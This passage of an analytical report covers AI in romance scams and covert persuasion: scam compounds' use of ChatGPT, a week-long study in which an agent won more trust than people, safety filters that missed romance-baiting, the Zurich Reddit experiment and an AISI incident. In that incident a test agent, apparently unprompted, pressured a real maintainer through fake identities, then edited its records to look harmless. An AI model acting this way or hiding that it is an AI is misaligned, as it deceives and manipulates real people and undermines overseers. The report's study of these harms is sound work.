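In the trust stage, a worker writes to the target every day, shares an invented life story and gradually mentions having done well from investments. Once the target trusts the worker, senior staff take over for the extraction stage. They show the target false profits on a fake trading platform and often allow a small withdrawal, then press for larger sums. When the target tries to take money out, the staff invent fees and technical errors.

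In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contact and trust, and the other 13% handled extraction, money laundering, technology and management. This split makes sense because most targets never pay, and each one who stays in touch needs weeks of attention. Extraction is short, and only a few targets reach it. The percentages come from a single division, but 127 of the 145 insiders described the same handover of targets to senior staff.

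### How the compounds use language models

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate, to adjust the tone of a message and to draft replies from the chat so far. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Some gangs were also trying out AI-written greetings, or having one worker use a model to answer several targets at once. Nobody reported a model running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

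The interviewees were people whom charities and field contacts could reach safely, so they may not represent every compound. But other investigators have found much the same. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by the Washington security nonprofit C4ADS, describes companies that build ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scam compounds. One product combines more than 20 models and tracks the mood of targets' replies, probably so that supervisors can check on the workers, who are often trafficking victims. Buyers of such software took in tens of millions of dollars, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

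*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a compound in Myanmar. Using AI software, he posed as a young Singaporean woman and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or around 1,700 a day, so most can't have received much more than an opening message. The software let him reach people in at least 17 countries, but a human was still doing the scamming.

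### A week of texting with two strangers

Gressel's team then tested whether a model could run the trust stage by itself. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a member of university staff, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants believed both partners were people. Thirty-two people started and 22 finished.

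Both partners followed a similar plan, which the team adapted from scammers' playbooks and kept platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app that stood in for the fake trading platform.

Participants then answered standard questionnaires about trust and closeness. Overall, they trusted the model more than the human (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and smaller for how reliable each partner seemed, where it could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the model. When asked to install an app, 46% installed the model's and 18% installed the human's.

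### What 22 people can show

The trust result is fairly reliable for this group because everyone rated both partners, so it doesn't matter that some people are more trusting than others.

The evidence that the model got more people to comply with the request is weaker. Of the 22 people, ten (46%) installed the model's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues give no p-value for this difference, and the p-value depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six people complied only with the model and none only with the human. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If no one installed both, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

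The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, which it had been mentioning since the fifth day as a friend's project. Some participants may simply have preferred a productivity app. Installing either app was free and probably felt safe because the partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, whereas presumably few of the ten would have sent the model their savings.

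The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed, so the model's lead over them could be smaller, or they could outperform it. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites the 46% and 18% figures as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators, a stronger claim than the study can support. The UK AI Security Institute's contest with debaters and canvassers is better evidence of how AI compares with skilled people, but it measured opinions and small donations after short conversations.

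Participants also had to chat every day, so the study doesn't cover the contact stage, when most targets drop out. But the model's task was probably harder because most participants had a university degree and a week is short compared with a real scam.

After learning that one of their two partners had been a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed something during the week and explained it away. One had asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. A specific warning during the week might therefore have helped, although real targets would not know that one of exactly two people was a machine.

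The study shows that a model could pass as a person for a week with educated adults and win at least as much trust as briefly trained staff. That may be enough for a gang, which only needs the model to keep a victim's trust until a specialist takes over.

### How an agent builds trust over days

The agent summarized each day's conversation and used the summaries the next day. It waited before replying and made occasional typing mistakes. If a participant went quiet, it sometimes got in touch first, after another model judged whether the person seemed open to hearing from it.

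Memory builds trust because it is usually a sign of caring. If a friend asks how your interview went, you infer that they were thinking about you, because people tend to forget what doesn't matter to them. A program can easily store everything, so its remembering isn't evidence that anyone cares, but a target who doesn't know it is a program can't take that into account. The agent's memory didn't have to be good, since people accepted its apologies when it forgot a participant's name and, on another occasion, when it introduced itself again.

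Because a model is always available, the conversation can become part of someone's day. A human worker with dozens of targets has to divide his attention among them, while a model can answer each target as if that person were the only one. One participant called their chat partner pleasant company and "almost addictive".

Consistent affection also helps, and a model can provide it because it doesn't get bored, tired or irritable as people do. Participants praised the model as a good listener who was interested in everything they said. The plan also included a day when the model pretended to be ill, which gave participants a chance to look after it.

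The study can't show how much each of these mattered, because the team never tested the agent with one of them removed. It is also uncertain whether trust would keep growing. In Kirk's four-week trial of openly artificial companions, the warm versions lost most of their advantage in how engaging people found them, even as people grew sadder at saying goodbye. A companion's appeal might last longer if people think it is human, but a one-week study is too short to tell.

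This is manipulation on any of the philosophical accounts, because the friend doesn't exist and the friendliness serves a purpose the target doesn't know about. Yet the target may be reasoning sensibly, since weeks of patient, attentive messages are normally good evidence that someone likes you.

### Why filters missed the conversations

Gressel's team tested three filters that check messages for harmful content: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. For ethical reasons, they used invented seven-day conversations, which GPT-4.1 wrote in the style of the contact and trust stages. The team counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

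| Type of conversation (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the filters detected the romance-baiting scam, and the flags they did raise were all mistakes. In one case, OpenAI's filter misclassified a fond joke about the target's awkwardness as harassment.

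OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language and missed every other scam too, so their failure shows little about romance-baiting. Llama Guard's failure is more informative because it caught most of the tax and shopping scams. Those contain threats or demands for money, while the romance-baiting conversations stopped before anyone mentioned paying. Asking about someone's day or remembering their sister's name is harmless in itself, and no single message reveals the harmful purpose of the whole conversation.

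Fact-checking doesn't help against these scams. A fact-checker can compare a false claim about a vaccine with trial results and publish a correction for everyone who saw it. When the model's invented persona claims to have a cold, there is no public record to check the claim against, and only the victim has read it.

Gressel and colleagues suggest judging the whole course of a conversation, for example by looking for intimacy that grows unusually fast, followed by talk of money. This is sensible but would be hard to do accurately. Suppose a platform has a million long private chats, of which 200 are scams, and a detector catches 90% of the scams but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 180 scams and about 10,000 innocent chats, so fewer than 2% of the flagged chats would be scams.

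Scammers also spread each scam across several services. The dating site sees only the opening messages, the AI company sees requests to translate or draft a reply, and the bank sees a customer buying cryptocurrency. Each would have to recognise the scam from only the part it sees.

A target also can't rely on asking whether they are talking to an AI. The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. In 300 answers, no model disclosed that it was an AI.

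### A benchmark for requests to manipulate someone

A model can also help a scammer by giving advice. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, June 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 110 requests. Half come from people who want to manipulate someone, for instance by making a false story more believable. The other half come from possible victims, such as someone asking whether it is safe to move to a private app.

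A small model, Llama 3.2, gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests, and with 60% when it had a general safety instruction. The researchers then had another model score each answer for specific tactics, such as isolating someone or faking an identity, and used a simple rule to block harmful answers. This eliminated harmful help without reducing the useful advice to victims.

The finding that the gate let through no harmful answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model decided what to block and graded the results. A different judge also found no harmful answers with the gate, but it rated only 36% of the ungated answers to manipulators as harmful, compared with the first judge's 69%. Human raters also often disagreed about which answers were harmful. In the main test, the researchers told the gate which requests came from manipulators. Without this information,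 it wrongly blocked an answer to someone who had asked whether a chat partner was manipulating them.

Tan and colleagues show that a safeguard for relationships has to take into account who is asking, since the same advice about secrecy can protect one person and help someone exploit another. But their safeguard judges one answer at a time, so it would probably let through most of the kind, ordinary messages that Gressel's agent sent.

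### What a conversation costs

Mass phishing is cheap because everyone gets the same message. A gang can send a million copies of a fake parcel notice and profit from the few people who pay. But the notice can't address anyone's doubts, and once investigators recognise it, a filter can block every copy. Romance-baiting takes weeks of labour per target and relies on large sums from a few victims, so workers drop people who seem poor.

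A language model could hold long, personal conversations with as many people as a phishing campaign reaches. Suppose the conversation with each target costs a gang $20 in labour, and one target in 200 pays. The gang has to take $4,000 from each payer to cover that cost. If a model cut the cost to $2 per target, $400 would be enough. People with modest savings would become worth pursuing, even if the model were no more persuasive than the worker it replaced.

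According to insiders, trafficked workers were still cheaper than language models in 2025, at least in the compounds they knew. But the price of using a model has been falling, and software is harder for the police to raid than a building full of captives. Gangs could therefore switch to models even if the models don't become more capable.

### Scams that models have already run

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest documented case, a network of fake dating apps. Digital Trends' *Looking for love?* reports that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas on over 20 apps talked to at least 25,000 people. About 75% of the matches were personas running on Claude, Anthropic's model, and instructed to hide that they were AI. Users paid for virtual coins to keep talking. When someone wanted a video call, a paid worker could appear on screen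 while another model suggested what to say.

The personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with users, or roughly 94 per user. If the personas wrote half of them, matching that output would take about 117 people, each typing one message a minute for 12 hours a day over the full two weeks. They would also have to keep track of 4,700 personas.

This network didn't need a separate stage for extracting money, because users paid throughout the conversation. In that respect it resembles the older dating platforms that ICIJ describes, whose marketing partners employ people as "chat operators" to build up human models' profiles and translate their love notes. The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates.

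Anthropic could see what its own model was writing, so the counts are probably reliable, but they don't measure how many users were fooled or how much they lost. The company presents its cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse. Anthropic would not see a gang running a freely available model on its own computers. A security researcher found that several of the network's supposedly separate apps shared code and servers. Even so, some stayed in the app stores for months after Anthropic discovered the network.

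In other cases that reporters describe as AI scams, a person ran the deception and used AI to make fake evidence. Police in Thailand arrested a man who had taken 21.3 million baht from a woman in 623 transfers, according to Chiang Rai Times' *Man Uses AI to Scam Women Our of 21 Million Baht* (2026). He used AI to forge bank statements and police documents, but he had met her at a massage parlour and carried on the romance himself.

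Evidence on voice scams is thinner. Khaleej Times' *Love, lies and algorithms* (2026) recounts a story from the fraud-prevention industry about a couple whose grandson seemed to call them asking for bail money while he was at dinner with his mother. Scammers had cloned his voice. In Hong Kong in January 2024, an employee transferred about HK$200 million to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like his colleagues. Ashraf notes that the criminals had recorded the fake video in advance, which makes it closer to static content than to an agent. Both scams relied on a familiar voice or face and a sudden demand, and neither involved a model building trust over weeks.

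National figures don't show how common AI-run scams are, because they don't include who or what wrote the messages. Romance-scam losses rose 38% last year, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. But losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission had already more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, mostly before the compounds took up ChatGPT. International bodies have mainly issued broad warnings. Ashraf cites two, neither of which counts conversations run by a model: Europol's view that deepfakes will be a significant threat to law enforcement up to 2030, and an INTERPOL assessment of growing deepfake fraud in Asia and the Pacific.

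Gressel and colleagues forecast that full automation of the contact and trust stages is inevitable, but they expect people to keep control of extraction, where a mistake could waste weeks of work. Part of this forecast has already come true on the fake dating apps, where a model handled most of the courtship of thousands of people. Draining someone's savings through a fake investment is harder, and in the documented cases human scammers still do it.

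## Invented people in a Reddit forum and an open-source project

The fake partner in a romance scam deceives one person in private, but invented people can also join public discussions, argue with strangers, vouch for someone else's claims or make a rare opinion look common. Troll farms have done this for years with paid staff. Language models have now done it too, in one case because researchers told them to and in another without being told to.

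### The experiment on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply awards it a "delta". The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post there anyway, through accounts that passed as ordinary people. They told the moderators once the experiment was over, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025.

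The researchers set out their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. A model filtered out posts that would need knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised ones, they also saw a profile of the poster. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already won deltas.
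3. To make the profiles, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The system produced 16 candidate replies, and a model acting as judge compared them in pairs until one was left.
5. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours.

The profiling instructions appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In them, the researchers told the model to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and mentions of a first job. They also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

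Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, a Washington Post article. The other 13 wrote about 10 to 15 comments a day, which must be their combined output, since the whole experiment produced only 1,500 to 1,700 comments. The draft mentions that no user ever suspected the comments were AI-written, and suggests that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But it leaves out the bans, which suggest that a platform can spot fake accounts even when its users can't.

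### Who the accounts claimed to be

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes three of the Reddit accounts. One posed as a man who had been the victim of statutory rape at 15, and another as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The third wrote "as a Black man" that the media had made Black Lives Matter go viral. A fourth account, arguing about immigration, described a Hispanic wife, her parents' journey from El Salvador and how her relatives voted.

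*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an instruction from the planned prompts that ruled out deception and lying about facts, but allowed the model to make up a persona and share details of its past experiences. These rules contradict each other. Someone who reads that a shelter worker has watched the "men vs women" argument hurt vulnerable people will reasonably treat it as testimony. If the shelter worker doesn't exist, the reader has a false belief about a fact that matters to the argument and, as with a romance scammer's invented life, no way to check it.

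Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. Using a language model to label each comment, they found that 43% claimed some identity in the first person, 46% referred to the other person's identity or group, and 67% did at least one of the two. About 75% cited outside sources and 65% appealed to personal experience, whereas earlier research on the forum had found that most human counter-arguments claimed no authority.

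These percentages are rough. One comment labelled as an appeal to experience explains why schools give detention, and the printed excerpt contains nothing about anyone's own life. The researchers also treat disagreeing with the poster, which 93% of the comments did, as a mark of the AI accounts, although the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post. The abstract lists confirmation bias among the mental shortcuts that the comments exploited most, but it ranked only fifth of eight in the researchers' own count, at 24%. The evidence that the models often invented a life for themselves is stronger, because anyone can read the comments.

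### The claimed success rate

The draft gives these results, which no journal or outside reviewer has checked.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers conclude that the AI accounts were three to six times as persuasive as people, and they rank the personalised replies above 99% of the forum's users. Both results rest on small counts. The models had replied to 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted. That left 478 posts, about 160 for each kind of reply, and roughly 70 deltas in total.

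Excluding the deleted posts, which were more than half of the total, could have distorted the result. If the people who left their posts up were more willing to award deltas, the success rate among the remaining 478 posts would overstate how persuasive the AI was. But even if none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the success rate would be 70 in 1,061, or about 7%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

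The comparison with humans has larger problems. The human figure covers all direct replies, including hasty ones, while each AI comment was chosen over 15 others. Willison points out that the human commenters were mostly limited to their own lives, so the experiment may only show that being able to invent personal stories helps people win debates. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis can't settle this, because they studied the text of the comments and not whether they changed people's minds. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) adds that some of the supposedly human comments may have been written with AI.

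A delta can also overstate how much someone was persuaded, because it can mark a small concession. A poster can award several, so some of these people might have conceded a point to a human commenter on the same day. Nobody asked them later whether they still held the new view.

The profiles made almost no difference, which fits the laboratory results on personalisation. But each group had only 160 posts, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

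Despite all this, the experiment has one advantage over the studies of paid participants, because its subjects were using the forum for their own reasons. Some of them publicly conceded a point to a machine they thought was a person. But they had also asked strangers to change their minds, which few people do.

### Objections, the researchers' reply and the missing paper

The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They filed a complaint with the university and asked it to stop publication. Their main objection was that the researchers had manipulated members who never agreed to take part, when much about AI persuasion could be studied in other ways. They cited OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without posting anything, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts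 on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Other researchers were at least as critical. The Atlantic took its headline from a quote by Amy Bruckman of Georgia Tech, who has studied online communities for over two decades. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether members would now trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. A loss of trust harms everyone who uses the forum, including people who never read an AI comment.

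The researchers replied that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people who know about a persuasion attempt don't behave like the targets of a real one. They said they had read every comment before it was posted and that none argued for a harmful position. That last claim is hard to reconcile with The Atlantic's report that one comment said there was some merit to the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center.

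The Zurich team's argument for secrecy has some merit, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that warning people that a chatbot will hide its goal can halve the chatbot's effect. But the team could have obtained consent without full disclosure. It could have set up a private forum for volunteers who knew that the researchers would withhold some details until the end, as in many psychology experiments, although those volunteers would probably have been more guarded.

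The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The committee's advice isn't binding, and the team broke the forum's rules anyway. The draft nonetheless describes the study as approved by the committee. The university at first defended the work, calling the risks minimal and the insights important, though the lead researcher received a formal warning.

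Reddit then threatened legal action, and within days the university announced that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised and permanently stopped using the data. One of them said the team had received dozens of death threats. Nobody outside the team can now properly check the success rates, and a full paper would probably have had to explain the deleted posts.

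### Agents that pressed a software maintainer

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent in a test came up on its own with a deception similar to the one people had chosen in the Zurich case. The account comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was responsible for the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off some of the safety filters that public users would face. In ten runs, the agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 during one long effort.

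That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, often a volunteer, decides which changes to accept. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and shut down the tests within an hour. Its investigation found no real-world harm.

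Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence on a hard task, made worse in some runs by a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. In other runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not forbidden the agents to approach outsiders, because it hadn't thought this necessary.

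The agent used manipulation to get a puzzle solved for its principal, who had no interest in the maintainer's opinions. This differs from manipulation that originates in a company's hidden agenda or in training that rewarded flattery. Any agent with a difficult task might resort to manipulation if a person is in its way.

AISI rightly advises caution about generalising from these events. They were few, the conditions were unusually permissive, and AISI can't yet tell when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. If the agent believed that everyone it met was part of the exercise, its behaviour was closer to Cicero's scheming in the game Diplomacy. The agent's belief matters for predicting what such a model would do in ordinary use, but it would have made no difference to the maintainer, who had to judge supporters who didn't exist.

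### The matplotlib dispute

Five months earlier, in February 2026, another maintainer had come under public pressure. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps run matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected the code because an AI agent wrote it.

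Shambaugh gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. He confirms that the agent's code was rejected and that it then attacked him, apparently to shame him into accepting the change. He also says the agent acted autonomously, but he couldn't have observed that, since he didn't know at first who owned it. The operator later came forward, according to the title of one of his follow-up posts.

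The agent may not have acted independently. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls the attacker an "alleged" AI agent and notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity posing as AI behaviour. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the dispute because it contained quotes fabricated by AI.

The matplotlib agent used one account and complained openly about the treatment of AI agents, so Shambaugh knew roughly what he was dealing with. It tried to make refusal damage his reputation, which is closer to intimidation than to deception. The agent in AISI's test invented people who seemed to want the change, to make accepting it look reasonable. Shambaugh could discount the attack once he recognised its source, but the maintainer in AISI's test first had to work out that his critics weren't real.

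Pressure from invented people has succeeded before. XZ Utils is a small compression program used in most versions of Linux. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code to it, while other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, complained that its lone maintainer was too slow. He eventually shared control with Jia Tan, who in early 2024 released versions with a hidden way in for attackers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it that March while investigating why his logins had become about half a second slower. There is no sign that AI was involved. The operation took more than two years of plausible, helpful work, which would take an agent much less effort than a person.

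### What several personas can do in one conversation

Most experiments on AI persuasion have paired one model with one person. A group of personas can do some things that a single chatbot can't.

The most important use of invented people is to create an apparent consensus. Suppose a residents' group is discussing whether to close the high street to cars, and you think the plan is as likely to be good as bad. You also think each neighbour judges such plans correctly six times in ten, independently of the others. If one neighbour supports the plan, the odds that it is good become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. If five support it, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. But if one operator runs all five accounts, you have at most one person's opinion, and the probability should be no higher than 60%. If the operator was paid to support the plan, the accounts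 give you no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%.

Your reasoning was sound, but you were wrong about how many people were behind the five comments. Fact-checking them wouldn't help, because each could be accurate. On the hidden-influence account, this is clearly manipulation, because the tactic relies on your assuming that five apparent neighbours are five different people, which used to be fairly safe.

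People also conform for less rational reasons. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants were asked which of three lines matched another, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors in about a third of the trials, even though the right answer was obvious. When one of the actors answered correctly, they conformed much less often. A false consensus should therefore be less persuasive in an open discussion, where a single real person can disagree, than in a small group or private channel where the operator controls most of the voices.

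Personas can also divide up the work. One account might propose the road closure, and a second might object mildly, then let the first persuade her. Watching a sceptic change her mind may be more convincing than hearing the argument directly. A third could keep the most effective opponent busy with questions until he tires and gives up. A single chatbot can't stage a sceptic's change of mind or make someone feel outnumbered.

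An agent can also build up a persona before using it to persuade anyone. An account that has chatted about gardening for six months looks like a neighbour by the time it mentions the road. In the AISI tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind, a crude form of coordination that nobody had organised.

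In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that groups of coordinating AI agents, which they call malicious AI swarms, could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus efficiently by imitating how people behave in groups. They argue about what the technology makes possible and leave its eventual impact open. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea to Africa. It describes how an operator could combine a name, clothing, an accent, religious symbols and political memories to make a persona seem to belong to a particular community. It also presents this as a plausible scenario, not something already observed.

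The Zurich experiment can't fill this gap in the evidence because it tested invented individuals rather than an invented crowd. Its 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so two of its personas almost never appeared together.

### How many people the exposed operations reached

In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided when each one should like, share, reply to or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

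A few months later, researchers at Vanderbilt University made public internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system that collects data on social media users and generates personas tailored to them. As sales material, they are evidence of what the company was offering, but weak evidence of how well the system works.

Like the operations in OpenAI's first report, the accounts that ran on Claude did not reach a wide audience. This was because new accounts have no followers and platforms remove many fakes early, as Reddit did in the Zurich experiment.

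This is good evidence against the idea that AI personas have already shifted public opinion on a large scale, although it covers only the operations that someone caught. The operator of the service that Anthropic described also wanted its accounts to maintain a long-term presence with fairly moderate political views, rather than to go viral. Nobody measured whether the real users who dealt with those accounts changed their minds.

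Personas do much better where people are waiting for a reply. The surviving Zurich accounts needed no followers, because every poster on r/changemyview has asked for an answer and will probably read it. The fake dating apps reached so many people for the same reason. Such places supply both the audience and the attention in the reach formula, so the operator only has to get past the moderators.

Audience size also matters very little when one person makes the decision. The agent in AISI's test had to convince a single maintainer, and XZ Utils had only one to wear down. Such an operation would score close to zero on any measure of how widely its messages spread, even if it succeeded and the code reached millions of computers.

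## Rules and defences made for content, applied to these cases

Platforms, fact-checkers and governments built most of their defences against online influence after 2016, when they worried mainly about false news. These defences depend on someone other than the target being able to see the message. They are much less useful against a scammer's private chat or an assistant that doesn't mention a fee, so lawmakers and AI companies have begun to write rules for the conversation itself.

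### Defences that need a public message

Fact-checks make people's beliefs more accurate. In experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK, published in 2021, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects lasted more than two weeks. People may still vote the same way, though. When researchers corrected claims that Donald Trump had made in the 2016 campaign, his supporters accepted the corrections but liked him no less.

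Cameron Martel and David Rand found that warning labels also work, reducing belief in false headlines by about 28% and sharing by about 25%. But Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that when some false headlines carry a warning, people rate the unlabelled false ones as slightly more accurate, presumably because they assume someone has checked them.

Platforms can also remove content or ban accounts, as Reddit did with most, but not all, of the Zurich researchers' accounts.

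A provenance mark is a signature or hidden watermark that records how someone made an image or video. It helps only if platforms keep and display it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI-generated video to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication of where it came from.

Public ad archives, such as Meta's Ad Library, show political ads, who bought them and roughly how many people saw them, so that opponents and journalists can respond. They depend heavily on advertisers declaring which ads are political. Researchers in Leuven and New York found that when Facebook judged whether undeclared ads were political, it was wrong 83% of the time.

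None of these defences works well on conversations. An archive of campaign texts could hold the opening message, which a person writes for many voters, but not the replies that the agent improvises for each one. A fact-checker would have approved everything the bank's assistant told its customer, because none of it was false. Only the company whose model wrote a flattering reply could add a warning to it, because the chat is private.

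### Disclosure, and Article 50 of the AI Act

The simplest rule for conversations is that people should know when they are talking to a machine. In the European Union this is now law, under Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list four duties:

- The provider of a system that talks to people must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious.
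- The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- An organisation that uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people must tell them.
- An organisation that publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made it. The duty does not cover text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

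All four have exceptions for law enforcement. The disclosure must come no later than the first interaction. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Enforcement may start slowly, because most member states were not on track to set up the responsible authorities by August, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

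Article 50 should help most against systems that pose as people, if their operators obey it. It does much less about an assistant that everyone knows is artificial. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions weakened its effect, but Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The bank's assistant could comply fully without ever mentioning the bank's fund targets.

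The AI Act's emotion recognition duty also has a gap, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The duty would probably cover the headset that fed heart rate and pupil size to a debating model, but not a companion app that infers from what a user types that she is lonely.

Disclosure could also mislead people, as partial labelling does. If all legitimate chatbots disclose that they are AI, people may become more confident that an account with no disclosure is human.

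### Auditing private conversations

Auditors who read private conversations to protect users also intrude on their privacy. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that tries to avoid this. A model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, and software groups similar summaries together. Another model then describes each group, and the system drops groups that cover too few people. Analysts see only the descriptions. In principle, they could notice that the same invented woman is asking strangers about their investments in thousands of chats, a pattern that would be hard to spot from any one chat.

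Clio is a company's tool for examining its own product, so outsiders have to trust what the company reports. The Princeton researchers who audited ChatGPT avoided that problem by sending identical questions through volunteers' accounts. Their method can show that an assistant's answers have changed, but not what the assistant tells people who ask other questions.

Software can also look for manipulation directly. Pi and colleagues had language models judge their simulated conversations. When the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, they almost never flagged an honest assistant, but they missed 73% of the manipulative ones. When they scored each conversation from 0 to 10, with a cut-off of 2, they missed 20%. The team chose the cut-off that worked best on these same conversations, so the improvement would probably be smaller elsewhere. Detection was most accurate for financial decisions, perhaps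 because misleading investment claims are easier to recognise than a nudge about a friendship.

Assistants that planned their approach beforehand received lower manipulation scores, but the simulated users followed their advice more often. A detector may therefore be worst at catching the most effective manipulators. Filters that judge one message at a time also have the weakness seen in the romance-baiting tests.

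When a gang runs a model on its own computers, only the platform carrying the messages can do any of these audits. On an encrypted service such as WhatsApp, the platform can't read the messages.

### Tests before release

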